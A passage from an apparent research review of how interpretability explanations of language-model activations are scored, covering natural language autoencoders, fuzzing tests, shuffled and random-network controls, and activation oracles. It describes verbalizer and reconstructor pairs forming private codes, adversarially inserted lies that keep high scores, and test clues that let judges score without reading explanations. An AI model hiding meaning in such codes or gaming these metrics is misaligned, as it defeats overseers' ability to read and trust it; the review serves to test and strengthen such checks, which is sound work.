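These correlations are less damning than they sound. FVE rises throughout training, so it correlates with anything else that rises, including hard-negative separation, which measures how well the explanations distinguish similar texts. The index also combines two different faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for the Claude models. Still, better reconstruction didn't make the claims more accurate in any of the studies.

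### Starting from false explanations

The Carthage experiments also included a much harsher warm start, in which Claude was told to write statements that were related to the text but entirely false. About an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

At first this hurt reconstruction badly. After the warm start, the reconstructor's FVE on Claude's texts was 0.33, compared with 0.61 for ordinary texts. But reinforcement learning almost closed the gap:

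| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary texts | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False texts | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

A claim counted as "plausible" if Claude Opus 4.8 judged it true of the text. Denamganaï cites the result as evidence that training for reconstruction doesn't by itself select explanations a reader can take at face value.

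An explanation with almost no true claims can still rebuild an activation, possibly because a few true details account for most of the reconstruction. Claude nearly always quoted the text's final words correctly, even when it was supposed to make everything up, and the paragraph about the final token contributes by far the most to reconstruction. An NLA whose warm-start texts contained only that paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. The other possibility is that the false claims vary systematically with the text. If the verbalizer wrote about Portuguese fishing villages whenever the text was about Latin American crafts, the reconstructor could learn that those villages indicate Latin American crafts.

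The experiment used one small, old model and a fifth of the usual number of training documents, and even the ordinary NLA made few plausible claims. It still shows that two NLAs can have nearly the same FVE even though one makes about ten times as many plausible claims as the other.

### Which claims the reconstructor uses

The best evidence that true claims help reconstruction more than false ones comes from a deletion test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed single claims from explanations and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. Removing a true claim increased the error more than removing a false one, and removing a false claim related to the text increased it more than removing an unrelated false claim. Both trends were noisy, and they consider the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

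Šekrst and Geld read the same result differently. They argue that if reconstruction rewarded truth, false claims should affect it equally whether or not they are close to the subject. The results fit the simpler rule that a claim helps if its words move the rebuilt vector towards the activation. True claims usually do this best because they tend to be closest to the subject.

Deleting a claim also doesn't show what happens when the verbalizer gets it wrong. For that, the evaluator has to replace the claim with a false one. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto did this for 1,517 specific claims in the released Qwen NLA's explanations, changing one at a time, and the reconstruction became clearly worse for only about 2% of them. The real share is probably higher because the test isn't very sensitive. A similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.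 Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends on the explanation's gist.

Most of the specific facts may not have been in the activation, since Dingeto's probes also had trouble finding them. Reconstruction can't test a detail that the activation doesn't contain, so the verbalizer can invent one with little or no increase in reconstruction error.

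An explanation can even contain lies and still score well. In another of Dingeto's tests, an adversary rewrote explanations to include lies while keeping the reconstruction as accurate as possible, and avoided about 87% of the loss in score that the lies would otherwise have caused. As a remedy, Dingeto trains the target model so that a linear probe can read chosen facts from its activations. The probe could then distinguish the adversary's lies from true claims with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 for a model without this training.

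### Swapping the meanings of words

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand an explanation correctly. Let $AV$ be the verbalizer and $AR$ the reconstructor. Let $\sigma$ be any rule that exchanges texts for other texts without ever giving two texts the same replacement, so that a rule $\sigma^{-1}$ can undo it. For example, $\sigma$ might swap "trademark" and "copyright" wherever they appear. Now apply $\sigma$ to everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor undo it before reading. The new pair computes

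$$(AR\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ AV) = AR\circ AV$$

The rebuilt activations are exactly the same as before, and so is every score that depends only on them. But if a user asked about trademarks, a person who reads the new explanation will believe the user asked about copyright. If $\sigma$ is a random permutation of all possible texts, a person learns nothing from the explanations, and the FVE still doesn't change.

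The proof rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that trained NLAs have scrambled meanings. Denamganaï accepts that FVE and readability could still go together among the NLAs that people train. We also have reason to expect some connection, because the proof concerns only the reconstruction score, while NLA training also uses a warm start and a penalty for drifting from it. The warm start teaches the verbalizer ordinary English, and the penalty discourages it from writing "copyright" where the warm-started verbalizer would have written "trademark".

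The warm start seems to matter. In early runs without it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes got garbled text even as the FVE rose. But the penalty preserves whatever the model learned during the warm start, so if Claude's texts were false, the penalty would help keep the explanations false.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested directly for hidden codes. They paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, and ran the reconstructor on the results. The FVE fell only a little, and the gap didn't widen during training. Summarizing an explanation or removing its contradictions lowered the FVE much more, but those changes also remove information.

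Paraphrasing or translating the explanation would expose a code that depends on exact wording or word order, but not one that consistently swaps meanings. If the verbalizer always wrote "copyright" for trademarks, a translator would write the French for "copyright", and the reconstructor could still decode it as "trademark".

A better test for swapped meanings uses a reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer. Dingeto ran this test on small artificial models whose texts came from fixed templates, so the true content was known exactly. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, false words that the reconstructor relied on. With the independent reconstructor, the share of these words that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still had an effect. When Denamganaï exchanged reconstructors in the released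 NLAs, only Gemma showed signs of such a code. Private codes are therefore a real danger, but the danger seems to be much smaller in full-sized NLAs that start from ordinary English.

### Identifying and explaining

Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that reconstruction only requires a text to identify an activation, not to explain what the activation does. This objection would apply even if every word in the text had its usual meaning.

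Šekrst and Geld use the example of asking Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Before answering "Austin", the model activates a feature for Texas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but a reader can learn how the model got to Texas only from the first. If both phrases led to the same rebuilt vector, they would get the same score. In practice, as Šekrst and Geld say, the rebuilt vectors would differ, but any difference would come from how the wording changes the vector, not from how well it explains the model's reasoning.

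Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that goes beyond identification. They edited explanations, ran the reconstructor on the original and edited versions, and added the difference between the two vectors to the target model's activation. Replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and changing related words made Claude end its couplet in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another case, the system prompt said even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made Claude give odd numbers more often.

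Šekrst and Geld accept that these activations affect the model's choice, but not that this shows a belief about rewards, since a representation of the instructions could respond to the edit in the same way. They want developers to report which state an explanation identifies separately from what it says the state is for, and to treat the claimed purpose as a hypothesis until someone tests it with this kind of edit.

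Their objection does little to weaken reconstruction as a measure of informativeness, since an informative explanation identifies an input. It is a stronger objection to the public claims for NLAs. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, describes it as one that "does speak for itself—literally". A high FVE can't support that claim for statements about what the model believes or intends.

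### What squared error misses

Reconstruction can also fail to reward information that does identify the activation. Lek and colleagues explain this with an example in which an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. For vectors of length 1, the squared error between the activation $h$ and a prediction $u$ is

$$\lVert h-u\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,h\cdot u$$

The error is 0 if the original and reconstructed activations point the same way, 2 if they are at right angles and 4 if they are opposite, as *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes. If the directions that an explanation leaves open have mean $\mu$, the lowest possible average error is $2-2\lVert\mu\rVert$. For example, the explanation "horizontal" leaves open right and left, which cancel out, so $\mu$ is zero and the average error is 2, the same as without an explanation. If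 the reconstructor guesses "right", its error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half.

| Explanation | Directions left | Surprisal | Lowest expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | all four | 0 bits | 2 |
| "horizontal" | right, left | 1 bit | 2 |
| "right or up" | right, up | 1 bit | 0.59 |
| "right" | right | 2 bits | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" both rule out half of the possibilities, but only "right or up" lowers the squared error. An explanation lowers squared error only by changing the average of the remaining possibilities, so information that leaves the average unchanged doesn't count. Real activations are unlikely to cancel out this neatly, and it is unclear how much information NLAs lose this way.

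### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues designed Flow-NLA to reward this missing information. Its reconstructor gets the explanation together with a noisy copy of the activation:

$$x_t = a_t h + b_t \varepsilon, \qquad a_t^2+b_t^2=1$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and the reconstructor has to estimate which part of $x_t$ is noise. Suppose the activation points right, but the noise has pushed $x_t$ halfway towards up. Without an explanation, the best guess lies between right and up. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up, so the guess moves towards right and the error falls.

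The amount of noise matters. If there is almost none, the reconstructor can read off the activation without the explanation. If there is almost nothing else, only the average is of any use, as with squared error. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels. With $\lambda=\log(a_t^2/b_t^2)$ as the ratio of signal to noise and $\hat\varepsilon$ as the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, the reward is

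$$R = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon\rVert^2\,d\lambda$$

Apart from a term that is the same for every explanation, this is a lower bound on $\log p(h\mid z)$, the logarithmic score of a forecast of the activation. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" scores about $\log 2$ nats (1 bit) more than a generic text, which matches the surprisal of "horizontal".

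Lek and colleagues trained NLAs with both rewards on the same three models:

| Target model | Reward | Classification accuracy | Accuracy at picking the real continuation | Claims that fail the source check | Writing defects per explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Squared error | 79.7% | 97.6% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 96.6% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
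| Gemma-3-12B | Squared error | 84.2% | 96.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 96.2% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Squared error | 77.5% | 96.0% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 95.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

The explanations were about as useful as before and contained fewer false claims and writing defects. On a third test, predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, they did somewhat worse for Qwen and Apertus and somewhat better for Gemma.

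It isn't obvious why Flow-NLA should reduce confabulation. The four-direction example shows how Flow-NLA can reward more information, but nothing in the reward requires claims to be true, as Lek and colleagues acknowledge. Denamganaï's argument also applies here, because the new reward would not change if the meanings of words were swapped and the reconstructor swapped them back.

The claims might also have become less likely to be wrong because they became vaguer. This happened when Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accurate claims throughout training. For a notice about a Korean language event, their ordinary NLA's explanation wrongly named two universities, while the explanation from the NLA trained with the extra reward mentioned only an academic event, probably at a university. Flow-NLA's steady scores on the classification questions are some evidence that its claims didn't become vaguer.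 But many of those questions are about broad properties such as topic, sentiment and tense, so an explanation could lose a lot of detail and still contain enough to answer them correctly. Rating the vagueness of Flow-NLA's explanations, as Bazzani and Mossing did with theirs, would help settle this.

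## Scores earned without the explanation or the network

An ordinary NLA's reconstructor receives only the explanation. A judge in a detection or fuzzing test also sees the test passages, and how the evaluator prepared them can reveal the answers. Even when the judge uses the explanation, a text written for something else might have scored just as well, or the explainer might have written it without learning anything from the network. Researchers use a different control to check for each problem.

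### Counting the marks

In a fuzzing test, a judge decides whether the marked tokens in a passage fit a description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) measured how well a simple rule could do on these tests without reading the descriptions or the words of the passages. The data were 1,001 tests stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 random features of an SAE for GPT-2 small. A rule that only counted marks had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that originally judged the same tests averaged 0.838.

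The number of marks gave the answers away because the scoring software chose marks differently for active and inactive passages:

- In an active passage, it marked every token whose activation was at least 30% of the passage's highest.
- In an inactive passage, it marked a fixed number of random tokens. It got this number by counting all the active tokens in the active passages, including the weak ones, and rounding up the average.

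Inactive passages therefore had 3.6 marks on average, and active passages had 1.9. In one test, every active passage had one mark and every inactive passage had two, so counting the marks was enough to get all 25 answers right.

Chen's rule has to be given the number of marks on the inactive passages, and it then answers "yes" for any passage with a different number. The software calculates this number from the feature's activations, which a judge never receives. Chen also tried a rule that needs only the marks themselves. It finds the largest number of marks on any passage in the test and answers "yes" for every passage with fewer. This rule scored 0.905, but Chen had found it by looking at the data. In a fairer test on 500 new features, it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On 27 tests of features from Gemma 2 2B, the same rule did slightly better than the language models,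 but the difference was too uncertain to mean much.

Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks by rerunning the scoring software. The software also reproduced the stored order of the passages in every test, which is good evidence that the reconstruction is right.

There is a limit to how well any rule based on the number of marks can do. If $P_+(k)$ is the share of active passages with $k$ marks and $P_-(k)$ the share of inactive ones, then

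$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left|P_+(k) - P_-(k)\right|\right)$$

The limit is 1 if active and inactive passages never have the same number of marks, and 0.5 if their mark counts have the same distribution. An evaluator can therefore remove the clue by drawing the number of marks on each inactive passage from the distribution for active passages.

In simulation tests, activations can also be predicted from token position alone. Neuronpedia's stored passages for these features are usually 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of those where the feature is active, the ninth token has the highest activation. Predicting a high value for the ninth token and zero for all others gives a correlation of 0.73 with the real activations. Jev, a commercial model that outputs probabilities for a fixed list of answers, averaged only 0.48 on 49 of these features when it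 used real descriptions.

OpenAI's published simulation data list each neuron's five most active passages first. Predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else gave a correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 could not have used this clue because it didn't see the order of the passages.

### Could have cheated, or did?

If a rule that ignores the explanation scores highly, a judge could have passed the test without the explanation, but may not have done so. To check whether one had, Chen gave each inactive passage the marks of an active one and reran the tests with Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original judges. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, while Llama's changed by only 0.001 from 0.861, so Llama evidently hadn't been counting marks.

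Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other main judge, may have used the position of the marked tokens. It accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked. Those passages could also be harder to judge, but that is a less likely reason for the drop because Llama accepted them only 4 points less often.

Chen proposes that evaluators report every score next to that of the best explanation-free rule on the same items. If $s(e)$ is the judge's score with the real description, $s(\tilde e)$ its score with a shuffled one and $s_0$ the best rule's score, then the score counts as evidence about the description only if

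$$s(e) > s_0 \ge s(\tilde e)$$

The original judges fail this standard, since their 0.838 is below 0.969. Llama's result with the corrected marks shows that the test, rather than the judge or the description, can cause such a failure. The standard is still useful because someone who sees only the 0.838 can't tell whether the test, the judge or the description is at fault.

Chen also recommends that evaluators cut passages at random points, so that the most active token can be anywhere, and match the marks on active and inactive passages. For simulation, Chen recommends separately reporting how well the predictions follow the activation from token to token within a passage, because a judge can get a fair correlation just by recognizing which passages are active.

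These results do not show that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong, because a clue that raises every feature's score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. Jev's scores for 49 features on the stored passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on passages without the position clue, and 0.51 with the scores from always predicting the middle token. By the criterion Chen set in advance, these correlations did not show that the clue distorted the ranking.

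But the test may not have been able to detect a distortion, because even when Chen planted a position clue in other passages, it raised the scores but barely changed the order. Chen also rescored two SAEs for Gemma 2 9B whose published fuzzing scores differ by 0.03. Removing the clues from the marks changed the gap by only 0.004. However, with or without the clues, the judge gave the higher score to the SAE with the lower published score, and neither gap was statistically significant.

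### Would another description score as well?

A shuffled control repeats the test on the same items, but with a description written for another feature. The judge should get about the same score both times if it ignores the description, or if both descriptions fit the items equally well.

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, used this control on a model that moves a robot arm according to camera images and a written instruction. They trained an SAE on its activations and had a vision-language model describe some of the features from video clips. A judge then read a description and predicted how active the feature was in new clips. These are some of the AUROCs:

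| Feature | Its description | With its own description | With another feature's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 | Placing a grasped book in the back compartment of a caddy and releasing it | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 748 | Lifting the book and carrying it toward the back compartment | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 35 | An empty arm swinging into the workspace before touching anything | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 850 | An open gripper approaching a moka pot it has not yet grasped | 0.42 | 0.95 |

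The description of feature 132 would look nearly perfect without the last column. Rogers and colleagues call descriptions like this accurate but not specific, because other features on the same task have similar descriptions. For feature 850, the borrowed description scored far higher than its own.

The gap between the columns can mislead in the same way as the mismatch penalty. Feature 35's own description scores barely better than guessing, yet the gap is 0.46 because the borrowed description led the judge to rank the clips almost exactly backwards. An evaluator should therefore report both scores.

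Each of these AUROCs has a margin of error of about 0.2 because the judge saw only around 24 clips per feature and task. The gap of 0.05 for feature 132, or even a somewhat larger one, could easily be chance. Across all 12 combinations of feature and task, the average AUROC was 0.76 with the right descriptions and 0.58 with shuffled ones. Rogers and colleagues therefore consider their method validated overall but treat the individual descriptions as hypotheses.

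Chen found a much clearer difference with ordinary web text. For each of 49 GPT-2 features, the test used about five active passages, cut so that the most active token could be anywhere, and five random ones. Always predicting the middle token gave a correlation of 0.003 with the real activations. Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 when given the right description and 0.013 when given a shuffled one. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 0.194 and 0.019, so both judges must have been using the descriptions.

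A shuffled control is a stronger test when the descriptions are borrowed from similar features, just as a lineup is harder when the wrong candidates are similar to the right one. The over-broad description "the word 'stop'" will easily beat a description about football, but it may not beat one written for a feature that is active on "stop" in other contexts. The robot features were a harder test in this respect because several concerned the same book or the same pot.

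### Answering from the input text

A description can score higher than its shuffled control and still contain nothing learned from the network. "The user asks how to renew a trademark" is very informative about which conversation an activation came from, but anyone who can read the conversation already knows it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if it can be obtained by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model. They tested whether existing benchmarks for activation explanations require privileged information.

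The benchmarks ask for facts such as the currency of a country that the target model has just read about. Li and colleagues tested two explainers. Patchscopes inserts one activation into an ordinary language model and asks it the question. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), a forerunner of activation oracles, fine-tunes the explainer first and gives it the activations for every token. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the input text and the question, with no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers over six kinds of fact:

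| Model | Patchscopes | LIT | Input text only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 27% | 61% | 68% |

Neither explainer beat the baseline on average, even though Patchscopes had one attempt for each layer that could receive the activation and was marked correct if any attempt was right.

The explainers might have read "dollar" directly from the activations, which would reflect what the target model knew about currencies. Or they might have recognized "United States" in the activations and answered from their own knowledge. The benchmark can't distinguish between these, and Li and colleagues showed that the second is possible. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations at one layer, then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama, which also got 64% right on average.

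To separate the target model's knowledge from the explainer's, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target on biographies of invented people. They then asked two explainers that hadn't read the biographies for each person's country, favourite food and other details. When the biographies followed the stereotypes suggested by people's names, one explainer, LIT, named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the details among the people, this fell to 3%, and LIT's answers matched the original stereotypes better than what the target had learned. With made-up names and details, neither explainer got any answers right.

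A reverse test paired an explainer trained on facts about the made-up people with a target that had not been trained on them. A faithful explainer should have got nothing right, because the target didn't contain the answers. LIT got 12% to 45% right, depending on the question. Some of these correct answers may be lucky guesses, since the explainer had learned at most ten possible answers to each question.

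The zeros are weaker evidence that explainers can't read information a target model has learned, because the activations may not have contained the biographies in an accessible form. A linear probe trained on activations for the made-up people was right only 18% to 38% of the time on people left out of its training data, again with at most ten possible answers.

### Text inversion

Text inversion is when an explainer recovers the input text from the activations and then restates it or answers from it. Activation oracles practice this in the roughly 600,000 training examples where they predict nearby words. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda give the example of a model that writes about modular arithmetic and then changes its mind. If the oracle describes the model as unsure about modular arithmetic, it may have detected the uncertainty or only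 recovered the words.

Jakkli and colleagues tried to rule out text inversion by using identical words in different contexts. They had the target model work through 25 problems, both with all the necessary information and with some of it missing. They then collected 54 phrases that occurred naturally in both cases, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle about the activations for these phrases. The oracle gave the same classification in both cases for 53 of the 54. Text inversion would produce this result, but it would also occur if the activations for such bland phrases didn't encode that anything was missing.

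In another experiment, they edited the target's earlier reasoning so that it reconsidered for a different reason, but left unchanged the words whose activations the oracle read. Whenever the oracle's answer changed correctly, it repeated a keyword from the text just before those activations. In one case, the target was checking that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edit made it check the last digit instead of using an algebraic identity. The oracle's answer changed correctly, but "units digit" appeared just before the activations.

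The oracle can also answer from its own knowledge without recovering any text. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle about subjects that Qwen3 censors, such as the persecution of Falun Gong. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so it has learned the same facts. It sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. They recommend this no-activation run as a standard check, along with tasks that text inversion can't solve.

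Bauer and colleagues reply that some of the poor results reflect how Jakkli and colleagues scored the answers. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" regardless of the question. On a test of whether the model was flattering the user, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, but the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83. This can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.60 on their own version of the task. Bauer and colleagues also found that the oracle needs enough activations as input. When asked why a model was about to backtrack, its average correctness score rose from 1.26 out of 5 with one activation to 2.10 with the last 50, which was higher than Qwen3-8B scored when given the full text.

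The strongest evidence that oracles can do more than invert text comes from models trained to hold information that isn't in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on narrow kinds of bad advice, such as risky financial tips, and gave the oracle the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on an innocuous prompt. The oracle could identify the kind of advice. Neither the prompt nor the oracle's training contained this information, so it must have come from the activations, as must the secret words that their oracles recovered. Jakkli and colleagues found a smaller example. An oracle detected that they had pushed a model's activations slightly towards a pirate theme, while a language model reading the output found no change.

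Some explanations do contain privileged information, but a good score on a benchmark that can be solved from the input text alone doesn't show that a given explanation does. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, from November 2026, still describes it as contested whether such descriptions reflect the target model or the explainer's own knowledge.

### Features of untrained networks

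For feature descriptions, the corresponding control replaces the trained network with one that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

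When they also tried replacing each occurrence of a word with fresh random noise as the network's input, scores fell almost to chance. This helps explain the main result. Even a random network normally gives "stop" the same starting vector every time the word appears, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only on "stop". The description "the word 'stop'" would be correct and its high score would be justified, but it wouldn't be evidence that the network had learned anything.

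Heap and colleagues measured how far each feature was tied to particular words. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its most active passages, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

The entropy of the tokens a feature is active on is zero if the feature is active on only one token. In the trained models, the average entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features there represented more abstract things. It stayed lower in the random models. Fuzzing scores don't reflect this difference because they give no extra credit for abstractness.

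The result does not mean that SAEs find nothing in trained networks. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, makes the same comparison on a Pythia model with a billion parameters. The trained model's SAE scored only slightly higher than the random model's on descriptions, but much higher on most tests that use labelled data, such as predicting a known concept from a few features, though one of these tests favoured the random model. Heap and colleagues also found a wider gap between trained and random versions of their smaller models, in line with earlier work at Anthropic on one-layer models.

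In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomized parts of the SAE instead. On Gemma 2 2B, their partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. But the version that best matched ordinary SAEs was not very random, because its directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. Such a direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction, while two random directions in a space of that size typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

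### The luck of the draw

Scores also depend on choices unrelated to the network or the SAE. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben and colleagues scored features from different types of SAE on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B while changing one other thing at a time: the text collection, the random sample of passages, the model that wrote the descriptions, or the wording of a description. For simulation scores on Pythia, the random sample accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The type of SAE mattered most for detection scores on Apertus, where it accounted for 11% of the variance and the text collection for 50%.

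They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is how much one feature's score varies when the evaluator repeats the test under other conditions. An ICC near 1 means that each feature keeps roughly the same score, and values below 0.5 are usually considered poor. When van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions and changed nothing else, simulation had an ICC of 0.86 for Pythia and 0.93 for Apertus. Fuzzing had 0.24 and 0.27, so its scores depended heavily on wording. With new random samples, every method had a poor ICC on both models.

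Average scores hid much of this variation, because they stayed fairly steady while the scores of individual features rose and fell. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as two random selections would. Choosing features to study by their scores from a single run may therefore mostly select those that scored well by chance.

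Differences in score between collections of texts are harder to interpret, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But scores were also unreliable between two collections of general web text. Van der Ben and colleagues used one judge and one layer per model, and they call their variance estimates approximate. They recommend at least repeating the test with new random samples and reporting the ICC.

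### Which control catches which failure

These controls can't replace one another. For example, repeating a test with new samples would never reveal Chen's counting trick, because the clue is present in every repetition.

| Control | Failure it catches | What can still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best explanation-free rule | The test items give away the answers | A description that fits other features equally well |
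| Shuffled explanation | The judge ignores the explanation, or another one fits as well | An over-broad description, if the borrowed ones are about unrelated things |
| Input text only | The explanation only restates the input or what follows from it | False claims about the model that the input can't settle |
| Explainer without activations | The explainer answers from its own knowledge | Text inversion |
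| Random network | The score doesn't depend on anything the network learned | A description of a learned feature that plays no part in the model's behaviour |
| New random samples | The score depends on which passages the evaluator happened to draw | A clue that is present in every sample |
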